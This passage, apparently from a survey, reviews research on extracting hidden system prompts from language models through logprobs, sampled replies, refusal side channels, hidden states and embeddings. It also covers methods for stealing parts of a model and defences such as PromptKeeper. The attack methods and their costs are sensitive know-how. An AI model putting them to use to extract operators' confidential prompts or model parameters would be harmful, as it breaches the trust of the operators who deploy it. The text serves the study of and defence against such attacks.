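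The gains from PILS also did not carry over to other models. An inverter trained on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat scored an F1 of 84.2 on that model's general instructions with 16 steps. It scored 47.4 on the thirteen-billion version without further training, barely above the older logprob method's 43.6, and did worse than the older method on the chat requests. On Mistral 7B Instruct, from a different company, it scored 37.7, while an inverter that reads only the text of replies scored 61.0. Nazir and colleagues speculate that PILS learns quirks of the model it trains on, whereas text contains so little information that an inverter has to learn something more general.

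An attacker would therefore need to train on the target model itself. That is easy if the operator uses an open-weight model, which anybody can download. For a closed model, the attacker would have to collect the training data through the paid interface. Two million prompts, with 16 steps each and 4,600 logprobs per step, would require about 147 billion logprobs. A smaller training set might be enough, but none of these experiments has shown that. Logprobs from commercial services can also be noisier than those the laboratory inverters used. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4.1 the same one-letter prompt for two weeks and found that the logprobs kept fluctuating around their averages, partly because a server processes several customers' requests together and the mix affects the arithmetic.

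### Model size and silent changes

The same algebra reveals the size of the model's hidden state, which its owner may want to keep secret. In the toy case, each set of logits is a point in a four-dimensional space, but the model can only produce points on a two-dimensional plane within it. An observer who collects enough outputs will find that every new one is a linear combination of earlier ones. The number of outputs collected that were not linear combinations of earlier ones is the size of the hidden state.

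Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, applied this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose size OpenAI had never published. They estimated from nearly 6,000 outputs that its hidden state contained between 4,600 and 4,650 numbers. Designers usually choose powers of two, so the true figure may be 4,096, and the excess may come from errors in the data. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have around seven billion parameters, but width alone does not determine the total, because some designs use only part of the model for each token.

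At about the same time, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the table W itself from two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The copy was exact apart from small errors and an unknown linear transformation. OpenAI confirmed the hidden sizes they had measured, 1,024 and 2,048. It also confirmed their figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo but asked them not to publish it. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the method beyond one layer. The result matters because the method worked on commercial models and OpenAI checked the results.

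The flat surface also serves as a fingerprint because it depends only on W. Editing the system prompt changes the hidden state but not W, so the logits change while staying on the same surface. Retraining the whole model tilts the surface. Finlayson and colleagues propose using this difference to tell a changed hidden prompt from a full update. The test cannot distinguish a new prompt from an update that alters some of the model's other layers but leaves W unchanged.

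Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper test that detects a change without identifying its cause. They request a single token several times on two occasions, average each token's logprob on each occasion, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. To judge whether the difference could be chance, they shuffle all the readings into two random groups many times and count how often the groups differ by at least as much. In the example from the first section, where a rule made the assistant more cautious, the logprob of "yes" fell by 0.14. Noise might obscure a shift of that size in a single reading, but averaging many readings would make it detectable.

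The experiments tested the method on 290 altered copies of five open-weight models. Given one altered and one unaltered model, the method scored the altered one higher about 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a test based on algebra questions and 67.0% for one that compares the wording of replies. Hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, while the alternatives would cost $332 and $146. All 290 alterations were to the models' weights rather than their system prompts, so the figures don't directly measure how well the method detects an edited instruction.

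Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues also checked 189 commercial endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. Nobody confirmed any of these changes. Two of the providers they asked declined to give details, and two did not answer. A new system prompt, new model weights and new server software would all have looked the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also counts edits to the system prompt among the changes a deployed model can undergo. It considers how an ordinary user could detect changes at low cost, though it models them mathematically as changes to the model's parameters.

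A rival with this access to the furniture shop's assistant could learn that something had changed just before a sale, but not what it was. The public may have a better claim to such information than the rival. Chauvin and colleagues point to three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

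### Limits on logprobs and logit bias

Interfaces normally return logprobs for only the few most likely tokens, while PILS needs thousands. A caller can get the rest by using logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen number to the logits of particular tokens before softmax, usually to ban or encourage a word. The caller raises an unlikely token's logit until the token appears among those returned, then corrects its logprob for the known bias. Logprobs can be recovered even when the interface returns none, since the caller can observe how much bias a token needs before the model outputs it.

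Withholding logprobs alone therefore makes extraction more expensive but does not prevent it. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the set of possible outputs would cost $410 with logprobs and $16,384 without them. After that, each further full set of probabilities costs much less to obtain, and anyone who has done the mapping can publish it. Removing logit bias is more effective. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, and Nazir and colleagues say removing it would block their attack.

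Without logit bias, a caller who receives the 20 likeliest logprobs gets 19 independent log-ratios per step, against thousands of unknowns in the hidden state. This severely restricts the caller but does not prove that prompts are safe. Llama 2's hidden state has 4,096 numbers and its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so by the theorem about an eighth of the logprobs hold everything that the full set does. Morris and Zhao's inverter still did badly until it received almost the whole distribution, because it could not use the information in partial data. Its results therefore do not establish a threshold below which prompts are secure. Twenty logprobs can also be enough to flag a suspected change, since the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored returned 20 at most.

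Morris and Zhao recommend returning only text and always choosing the most likely token, so that repeated queries reveal nothing about the probabilities. This works only if callers also cannot use logit bias. If they can adjust the logits, always choosing the most likely token gives them an exact result from every test.

Carlini and colleagues list milder measures. A provider could forbid the use of logprobs and logit bias in the same request, which would make their attack about ten times more expensive, or replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens. It could add noise to the logits, though this would reduce usefulness somewhat. It could also add extra dimensions filled with random numbers, so that the model appears wider than it is. This last measure was not designed to protect prompts. Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed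 their interfaces to make the attack harder.

All of these limits also affect honest users. Developers use logit bias to keep replies within a required format or to steer a model without retraining it, and they use logprobs to judge how confident a model is. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, introduced logprobs for Google's Gemini models as a way to build more reliable applications. For instance, a program that sorts customer complaints can pass a case to a person when the model gives its chosen category a probability of only 0.55. Without logprobs, outside auditors also lose the cheapest known test for unannounced changes to a model.

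Finlayson and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the benefits of this openness outweighed the harm to providers. They argued in part that prompt inversion was already a known threat and that their methods only made it more efficient. But efficiency turned out to matter a good deal, because a year later the PILS paper, which Finlayson co-wrote, used the same algebra to more than double the recovery of user prompts. The 2024 conclusion may still be right for system messages, where the gains were modest, but it can no longer be defended by arguing that greater efficiency hardly matters.

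Providers have meanwhile become more restrictive, though not uniformly. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, whose examples use the current GPT-6.2 Astra, still lists both settings, with logit bias from −100 to 100 and logprobs for up to 20 tokens at each position. It also states that support differs by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report that several GPT-5 models return the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", while other users still obtained logprobs from GPT-5.1. Even where both settings work, the changes OpenAI made after the 2024 disclosures may prevent a caller from combining them as the experiments did.

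Google withdrew logprobs from Gemini 3 within a year of introducing the feature. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug. A reply, apparently from Google's staff, said it was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". The reply gave no reason, so the withdrawal cannot be treated as a security measure. Developers in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, describe requests that stopped working that day, including one from a program that used Gemini as a classifier. Google's newer Interactions interface has no settings for logprobs, according to a developer's post in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

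Logprobs remain common elsewhere. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and 164 of them (23%) returned logprobs. Fireworks and Microsoft's Azure returned five per token position, xAI returned eight, and the other providers that returned logprobs gave 20.

These provider rules matter most when the caller did not write the hidden text. An operator who calls a model directly already knows its own system prompt, and could use logprobs only to study instructions that the provider has placed above that prompt. If the furniture shop's software returns only text to customers and does not let them set logit bias, they cannot carry out the experiments described here, whatever the provider offers. The shop can still use logprobs internally.

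## Laboratory experiments on ordinary replies and refusals

A customer who sees only text can still learn about hidden instructions, because the instructions change how often the model gives each possible reply. In the earlier example of the cautious assistant, the operator's rule raised the probability of "perhaps" from 0.24 to 0.35. If the software draws tokens at random, a single reply gives very little evidence of whether the rule exists, with a best possible advantage of about 0.1. Counting how often "perhaps" appears raises the advantage to about 0.75 with 100 independent replies and about 0.98 with 400. Text can therefore reveal the same rule as logprobs, but much more slowly.

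In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how system prompts affect replies from four commercial model families (Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen). They asked each model questions from public test collections under an original prompt, a paraphrase of it, and a prompt for a different task in the same field. They then converted the replies into embeddings and measured how close each set was to the replies under the original prompt. On average, the choice of prompt accounted for 24.4% of the variance in this closeness. The figure was 42.9% for school mathematics problems, where a prompt can change how the model sets out its working, but only 1.7% for a general knowledge test, where nearly any prompt leads to the same answer. Long, free-form replies therefore reveal far more about the prompt than short factual ones.

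### Rebuilding a prompt from replies

*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) introduced output2prompt, the text-only method against which PILS was compared. It collects up to 64 replies to ordinary questions that don't ask for the hidden prompt. An inverter encodes each reply separately, joins the results and generates a guess at the prompt. Training an inverter took four hours on a single graphics processor. Increasing the number of replies from 64 to 256 raised BLEU on user prompts only from 56.8 to 57.7.

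Zhang and colleagues tested the method on system prompts as well as user prompts. They knew of no large public collection of system prompts, so they had GPT-3.5 write about 26,000 from the names and descriptions of real applications in the GPT Store. They trained the inverter on 25,000 of these and tested it on others. They also tested it on the two small public collections, one of GPT Store assistants and one of ChatGPT roles, that were later used to test PILS.

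Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, argue that a model able to turn prompts into replies already contains much of what an inverter needs. Feeding replies directly back into the model rebuilt prompts very poorly, so they put a trained encoder in front of it. The encoder converts replies into the model's internal format, and the unchanged model then generates a prompt from them. The encoder first learns to give similar representations to different replies from the same prompt, which removes some of the randomness in their wording, and then trains on pairs of replies and prompts. The method matched output2prompt with 20 to 30% of the training data, but it requires a copy of the target model's weights, so it threatens operators who use open-weight models but not those who rent closed ones.

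The table compares results on system prompts. The last column gives the share of guesses that GPT-4o rated as similar to the original in what they would make a model do or say.

| Method and test prompts | Target model | BLEU | Token F1 | Judged similar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| output2prompt, synthetic | GPT-3.5 | 36.8 | 73.8 | 99.0 |
| output2prompt, real GPT Store | GPT-3.5 | 6.4 | 37.6 | 65.5 |
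| output2prompt, ChatGPT roles | GPT-3.5 | 2.1 | 28.8 | 77.2 |
| output2prompt, synthetic | Llama 2 Chat | 21.3 | 49.9 | 79.2 |
| Invariant latent space, synthetic | Llama 2 Chat | 24.3 | 53.3 | 94.2 |

Both methods recover meaning much better than wording. The method of Ye and colleagues recovered two of 500 synthetic system prompts word for word, and output2prompt recovered none. On user prompts, which are shorter, the method of Ye and colleagues recovered 10.4% exactly and output2prompt recovered 4.0%.

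The high scores on synthetic prompts are weak evidence of how well inverters would recover real operators' prompts. GPT-3.5 wrote the training and test prompts to the same specification, so an inverter can learn their shared style and fill in only the subject. On prompts that people had written for the GPT Store, output2prompt's BLEU fell from 36.8 to 6.4. Ye and colleagues tested system prompts only from the synthetic collection, so their 94.2% does not show how well their method works on prompts written by people. The judge's similarity ratings are also erratic. When Zhang and colleagues tuned their inverter on 50 role prompts, F1 rose from 28.8 to 47.9, but the share judged similar fell from 77.2% to 54.5%.

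In *PromptKeeper*, Jiang, Jin and He (2024) ran output2prompt against Llama 3.1 8B with real GPT Store prompts, and its guesses scored an F1 of 33.6. As a control, they removed the system prompt, and the guesses still scored 22.0 against the same prompts, though the model had never received them. About two thirds of the original score therefore reflects vocabulary that such prompts share, and only the remaining third is evidence of a leak.

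Unlike PILS, output2prompt works on models it wasn't trained on. The inverter trained on GPT-3.5's replies scored an F1 of 74.7 on that model, 61.1 on GPT-4 and 74.5 on Mixtral 8x22B, without further training. An attacker can therefore train on a cheap model and use the inverter against an expensive one. The attack recovers less of long prompts. The inverter had learned to write about 200 tokens, so when the hidden prompts averaged 433 tokens, its guesses averaged 204 and BLEU dropped to 14.0. It would presumably recover only a summary of the furniture shop's 900-word prompt.

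In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to predict the previous token instead of the next one, so it can start from the end of a reply and continue past its beginning into the prompt. They train it first on text that the target model generates, then on a few hundred pairs of prompts and replies. Once trained, it needs only one reply.

The tests used only user prompts, mostly 25 to 30 tokens long, so they are not yet evidence about system prompts. The main target was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open-weight model. On its chat version, the backward model recovered more of the wording than the best version of output2prompt, with a BLEU of 63.1 compared with 40.6. Output2prompt was slightly ahead on embedding similarity, at 89.4 to 86.1. When the replies came from Llama 2 7B Chat instead, the backward model's BLEU fell to 17 while its embedding similarity stayed at 84,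 which suggests that it still recovered the subject of the prompts but not their wording.

Suhail and colleagues also report an "exact match" of 64.8%, but this must measure something looser than complete recovery. A prompt recovered whole has a token F1 of 100%, so average F1 cannot be lower than the share of prompts recovered whole, and their average F1 is 63.6%. The exact-match figure is therefore not comparable with the exact-match percentages of the other studies.

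These inverters can do commercial damage without reproducing a prompt's wording. Serpa and colleagues describe a 2025 attack on PromptBase, a shop that sells prompts. The attack used the one free example shown in each listing to clone 46% of the prompts sampled.

### Testing whether a known prompt is in use

The consultancy that suspects the furniture shop of using its template has an easier problem, because it already has the text. Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues developed a statistical test for this purpose, Prompt Detective, in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025). *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes the test's procedure and adapts it to audits of ideological bias.

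The consultancy asks the suspect service a list of questions, several times each, and asks the same questions of a model running its own template. It turns every reply into an embedding, averages the embeddings in each group, and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages. The similarity is 1 when the averages point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. To test whether the observed similarity is unusually low, the consultancy shuffles the replies to each question into random groups, as in the test for changed logprobs. The p-value is the share of random splits with a similarity at least as low as the one observed.

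The number of replies limits what such a test can detect. With one question and three replies per group, there are only ten ways to split the replies into two groups, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.1. Adding a second question raises the number of splits to 200 and lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.005.

A small p-value is evidence that the prompts differ, which clears the suspect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the test will wrongly clear about 5% of services that use the template unchanged on the same model. The opposite error, failing to detect that an innocent company's prompt is different, has no fixed rate. It depends on how much the prompts differ and how many replies the consultancy collects. With few replies, the test would find no difference between almost any two prompts, so a result of "no difference" supports an accusation only if the test was large enough to detect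 one.

Levin and colleagues found that even minor changes to a system prompt produce a distinct distribution of replies. The test is therefore good at excluding prompts that are merely similar, but someone who copies a prompt and edits a few sentences may also be cleared. A different underlying model would change the replies too, so the consultancy has to know which model the shop uses or try the ones it might be using.

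Chen and colleagues designed their method for copiers who edit. Instead of asking whether two sets of replies are identical in distribution, they ask whether the suspect is closer to the original than an unrelated prompt is. For each question they calculate

gap = cos(original, suspect) − cos(original, unrelated)

where each word in brackets stands for the average embedding of the replies under that prompt. They tested 128 combinations of subject, original model and suspect model, using 288,000 replies. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a question put to a copy gives a larger gap than a question put to an unrelated prompt, so guesswork scores 0.5. It averaged 0.876 when the copy ran on the same model as the original and 0.725 when it ran on a different one. Heavy paraphrasing of the prompt made little difference and left the AUC at 0.889 or more in tests on Claude.

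The method failed, with an AUC of 0.5 or less, in 11 of the 128 combinations. Chen and colleagues trace five of these failures to a data-loading error. Most of the others involved very short replies or pairs of models with clashing styles. In one case the AUC was 0.239, which means the unrelated prompt usually looked more like the original than the copy did. Adding one instruction about tone cut the AUC on one short-answer task from 0.978 to 0.547. Chen and colleagues advise against relying on the method when the copier knows about it.

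Chen and colleagues also propose asking 25 questions and declaring the prompt a copy if more than half of the gaps are positive. Since 78.6% of questions put to copies gave a positive gap, they calculate that this rule catches a copy more than 99.9% of the time. They give no rate of false accusations, and it could be very high. Their model assumes that the average gap for an innocent suspect is about zero. If an innocent suspect's gaps are as likely to be positive as negative, the rule would wrongly accuse half of innocent suspects. Requiring 18 positive gaps would reduce false accusations to about 2% and detection to about 85%, assuming that the questions are independent. An owner could treat a positive result as a reason to investigate further, but hardly as proof.

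*PromptCOS* (2025) deals with another option, watermarking the prompt before anyone copies it. The watermark must be detectable and distinctive, survive attempts to remove it, and not make the replies worse.

All of these tests work equally well for someone who does not own the prompt. A rival with a leaked or guessed prompt can use them to confirm that the furniture shop uses it.

### Refusals that depend on the secret

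Operators often tell a model to refuse questions about its instructions, but refusals become a side channel when they depend on how close a message comes to the secret. Serpa and colleagues ran a small test of this in an appendix to their study of direct disclosure. The system prompt contained a random code and an instruction not to reveal it or confirm or deny guesses. They gave three models a harmless task 20 times, then 20 more times with a piece of the code included in the material.

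| Model | Refusals without the piece | Refusals with the piece | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.5 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 |

Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the piece made no difference, a split as uneven as MiMo's would occur about once in 300 such tests, and one like DeepSeek's even less often. But the test used only one piece of one code and did not attempt to recover the rest. It shows that the signal exists in two models but does not measure how much of a secret the signal would reveal. Twenty trials without a refusal don't prove that Gemini never shows the pattern.

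MiMo sometimes explained a refusal by mentioning the information it had to protect. DeepSeek gave no such explanation, but an observer could learn as much by counting its refusals. Training a model to refuse more discreetly would therefore not stop the leak. Gemini completed the task, which revealed nothing because the piece of code was already in the tester's message. The instruction to protect the code made the replies of two models depend on that code, in a situation where a model without the instruction would have had no reason to react.

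### Replacing a reply instead of refusing

Jiang and colleagues conclude from this problem that, in general, when a model's reply would leak the prompt, the user should instead receive a reply that looks as if there had been no leak to hide. Refusing is standard practice for harmful requests, where it does not matter if the user knows that a safeguard acted, but that knowledge does matter when the safeguard protects a secret.

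Their defence, PromptKeeper, checks every reply before the user sees it. Searching for copied phrases would miss a translation or a paraphrase, so PromptKeeper uses the model's own probabilities. For a reply of n tokens it calculates the average logprob:

M = (1/n) × Σ log Pr(token i | system prompt, question, earlier tokens)

A reply that restates the system prompt is highly predictable to a model that has the prompt in front of it, whatever language the reply is in. In advance, the operator generates one set of replies without the system prompt and another set that reveals it, and fits a bell curve to the values of M in each. For a new reply, PromptKeeper compares the heights of the two curves at M:

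Λ = (height of the "leaking" curve) / (height of the "no prompt" curve)

The PromptKeeper defence treats a reply as leaking unless Λ falls below a threshold. The operator sets the threshold by choosing α, the share of leaking replies that may go undetected. Jiang and colleagues used 5% in their main tests. PromptKeeper discards any reply it treats as leaking and generates another with a dummy prompt, which has the same length and language as the real one but contains only general instructions.

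To show why the replacement is necessary, they built an assistant for drafting emails whose system prompt set a word limit. One version of the defence returned a blank reply when it detected a leak. These blank replies clustered around the true limit, so an observer could use them to find the number. With dummy-prompt replies instead, the assistant behaved the same way for every number they tried.

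They also measured how well two kinds of attack rebuilt 79 real GPT Store prompts. The table gives token F1, and its last column shows the score when the model had no system prompt, which is the lowest score to expect from an attack.

| Target and attack | No defence | PromptKeeper | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct requests for the prompt | 56.3 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary questions | 33.6 | 24.5 | 22.0 |
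| Mistral 7B, direct requests for the prompt | 59.2 | 16.7 | 16.2 |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary questions | 37.2 | 27.8 | 21.5 |

PromptKeeper almost eliminated the leak through direct requests. It did less well against output2prompt, the attack that used ordinary questions. Taking the no-prompt score as zero leakage, about a fifth of the original leak remained on Llama and two fifths on Mistral. Other defences barely affected this attack. An instruction not to disclose the prompt lowered the F1 on Llama only from 33.6 to 31.5. A filter for suspicious questions lowered it to 31.9, a small effect, as expected, because the attack's questions were not suspicious.

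PromptKeeper's drawback is that some users receive replies written without the operator's instructions. A customer who asks the furniture shop's assistant what it can do might get a general chatbot's answer. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate replies from 1 to 10 for how well they followed the system prompt, and found that PromptKeeper balanced following the prompt with keeping it secret better than the alternatives they tried. Raising α made replies follow the prompt more closely but also leaked more of it. The ratings don't show whether this trade-off is acceptable for a guardrail. If the real prompt forbids discounts above 15 per cent, a reply written under the dummy prompt has no such limit, and the shop would need to enforce the limit in ordinary software.

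The check allows some leaks by design. Its 5% tolerance applies to each reply, so an observer who provokes 100 leaking replies can expect about five to pass. Regenerating a reply also takes longer, and the experiments compared the content of replies but not their timing. For services that stream text, Jiang and colleagues propose checking the reply as it grows and switching to the dummy prompt partway through. This avoids starting again, but the user will already have seen the text sent before the switch.

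Many operators could not use PromptKeeper because it needs logprobs, which many commercial interfaces do not return. It also works best with a fixed system prompt. If the software copies different documents into the prompt for each question, the operator has to estimate new curves every time. Jiang and colleagues tested only models with seven or eight billion parameters. They expect the method to work on larger models but have not shown that it does.

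Sampling replies more randomly or adding noise to the model's calculations helps even less. When Ye and colleagues made sampling much more random, their inverter's BLEU on user prompts fell only from 35.4 to 30.1. Adding noise to the model's first layer protected prompts better, but the setting they considered a reasonable balance also lowered the BLEU of the model's normal output by about 8%.

### Rules that show in behaviour

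Even a perfect version of PromptKeeper would leave one kind of leak, because a useful system prompt has to affect the replies. If two prompts lead to different distributions of replies in some conversation that customers can have, a customer can detect the difference by repeating that conversation enough times.

A customer who haggles with the furniture shop's assistant will discover the largest discount it grants, however well the shop hides the instruction that sets this ceiling. The ceiling holds less than six bits of information, so six well-chosen requests are enough to find it if the assistant applies it consistently. No defence can prevent this without also preventing the assistant from applying the rule.

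Behaviour reveals less about how the operator phrased the rule, because many wordings produce the same behaviour. Ye and colleagues note that a model that answers "2" may have received "1+1" or "3−1". An observer also learns only about situations that arise. Zhang and colleagues describe a system prompt that makes a model act as a historian until the user enters a particular keyword, after which it acts as a futurist. Without the keyword, output2prompt would recover only the historian instruction. A rule like this stays hidden as long as nobody triggers it, so an operator can conceal an unannounced feature this way, but not a discount policy that customers test every day.

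## Theory and experiments on embeddings, hidden states and expert routing

A model's replies and refusals show how a hidden prompt affects its behavior but reveal little of the prompt's wording. The intermediate values the model computes while producing a reply can reveal the wording itself. Only someone who runs the machines or breaks into them can see these values, so ordinary users of a chat product cannot.

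The company that hosts the furniture shop's document search holds an embedding of every stored text. A model processes text in steps called layers, and each layer produces a hidden state for every token. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, describe two outsiders who also receive these states as part of their normal work. One is a partner that runs some of the layers when a model is split between machines, and the other is an auditor who examines internal states for signs of false answers or misuse. Insiders and thieves can obtain the states without permission.

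A hidden state has enough room to encode a long text. In the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, it consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. The shop's 900-word prompt is about 1,200 tokens long. Each token is one of roughly 128,000 possibilities and so carries at most 17 bits. The whole prompt therefore needs at most about 20,400 bits, less than a third of the hidden state's capacity. This doesn't prove that the prompt can be recovered, because a model could still give many different prompts the same hidden state.

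### Different prompts, different hidden states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under certain conditions, any two different prompts produce different hidden states at their last token with probability one. "Injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem covers models that process text from left to right, have a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, and consist entirely of functions that are smooth in a strict mathematical sense. The developer must choose the starting weights at random from a continuous range, then train the model for a finite number of ordinary steps, each a limited correction to the weights.

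The proof starts with two prompts, s and s′, and measures the squared distance between their final hidden states r as a function of the model's weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The two prompts collide when h is zero. Because every part of the model is smooth, h is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Randomly chosen weights therefore fall outside that set with probability one. Training can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it doesn't collapse a region with volume into that set, so the result still holds after training. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, it also holds for every pair at once.

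Someone can still deliberately build a model with collisions, for example by giving two tokens identical initial embeddings. Rounding on real computers also breaks the theorem's assumptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which extends the theorem from hidden states to next-token probabilities, notes that real weights and states have finite precision. The theorem therefore describes an idealised model, and the evidence that its conclusion holds for real models comes from experiments.

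Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in six models and found no collisions. They then added every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. Storing each weight in four bits, a common way to save memory, also caused no collisions, even in a model with 70 billion parameters.

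Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, rounded the states instead of the weights. At eight bits all the sampled prompts stayed distinct, but at four bits a few collided, mostly in the deeper layers. The two results are compatible because rounding the weights gives a slightly different model whose states are still finely graded, whereas rounding the states merges close neighbours. Von Strauss also found that as prompts grew longer, the hardest pairs to separate moved closer together relative to the number of tokens in which they differed. System prompts are often long, so they may be more exposed to rounding errors than the short texts in most experiments.

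### From uniqueness to recovery

A unique output can still be hard to reverse. Cryptographic hash functions, for example, give practically every file its own short fingerprint, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover an unknown file from its fingerprint. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) therefore distinguishes between having unique outputs and having an inversion that is feasible to find and carry out.

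Nikolaou and colleagues found such an inversion for an observer who has the model's weights and the hidden state at every position of the prompt. Their algorithm, SIPIT, works because each state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. The observer tries tokens in the first position until the model produces the observed state, keeps the match, and moves on to the second. A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V needs at most T × V trials, compared with V^T for guessing the whole prompt at once. For ten tokens and Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,255, that is 1.3 million trials instead of about 10^51. SIPIT also uses the size and direction of each mismatch to choose promising tokens first, and on Llama it tried an average of 0.21% of the vocabulary per token.

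SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts exactly on GPT-2 Small. Each prompt was 20 tokens long, and ten were random strings of tokens. Recovery took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with more than an hour when the algorithm tried tokens in random order. SIPIT also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with four-bit weights, taking about two minutes per prompt on Mistral and nine on Llama. It still works when the observed states contain errors, provided each error is less than half the distance between the states of the two closest candidate tokens.

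These results depend on having a hidden state for every token. The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it to future work. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) concludes that any system that caches, logs or transmits hidden states is handling a functionally lossless copy of the input. That is fair if someone has the model's weights and the full set of states, but so far it is true only in principle for a single state.

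Confirming a known text is much easier. An observer with the weights can run a candidate prompt through the model and compare the resulting states with the observed ones. If the observer has only the last state, the comparison also requires the customer's message, which affects that state. The states at the system prompt's positions do not depend on later text, so they are the same for every customer. An insider with these states could tell at once whether the furniture shop uses the consultancy's template.

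In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) studied where recovery fails. They also used GPT-2 Small and ten-token prompts, with the last layer's state at every position. Their method adjusts a vector that need not match any real token until the model's state fits, then picks a real token nearby. It recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. Allowing more adjustment and checking more nearby tokens raised exact recovery to 97.5%, but increased the time per token from 15.4 to 27.5 seconds. On the same kind of text, SIPIT took 0.65 seconds per token and made no errors.

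Most of the slower method's failures involved very common words and punctuation, such as "the" and the comma, whose input embeddings lie close to many others. It recovered names, technical terms and digits almost perfectly. Słowikowski and Majewski suggest that random passwords may therefore be easier to recover than ordinary prose, though they did not test this. If so, hidden states would differ sharply from logprobs and replies, where credentials are the hardest thing to reconstruct. After a wrong token, the mismatch between predicted and observed states jumps by many orders of magnitude, so an attacker would know which recoveries to trust without seeing the original.

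A typical system prompt is much longer than ten tokens. If errors occurred independently at the rate implied by 97.5%, only about 8% of 1,000-token prompts would be recovered exactly, unless the attacker went back to repair the errors. Dong and colleagues provide the best evidence on long texts. From a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, they reconstructed a 4,112-token medical prompt with a token F1 of 86.9. Their attack estimates the inputs to the first layer, then finds the nearest tokens, and it requires the model's weights. For observers without the weights, they trained an inverter on texts similar to the victim's, which reached an F1 of 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. Keeping the weights secret therefore prevents exact recovery by SIPIT, but an observer can still recover most of the words.

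### Inverting embeddings

An embedding encodes a whole passage as one list of numbers, so an observer cannot recover the text one token at a time. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) instead guessed the whole text and corrected it repeatedly. One network generates a first guess from the embedding. A second network takes the guess, its embedding and the difference between that embedding and the target, and generates a better guess. On 32-token passages, the first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the passages exactly, and pursuing several guesses in parallel raised this to 92%.

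The table compares those results with the ones in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026), which applied the same method to newer commercial embedding models.

| Study | Embedding model | Texts | Recovered exactly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base (open) | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 92.0 |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, 32 tokens | 60.9 |
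| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, about 81 tokens | 8.0 |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Health questions and requests, 60–80 characters | 47.4 |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | General instructions, 60–80 characters | 24.5 |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Mistral's mistral-embed | General instructions, 60–80 characters | 18.5 |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Computer code, 60–80 characters | 9.8 |

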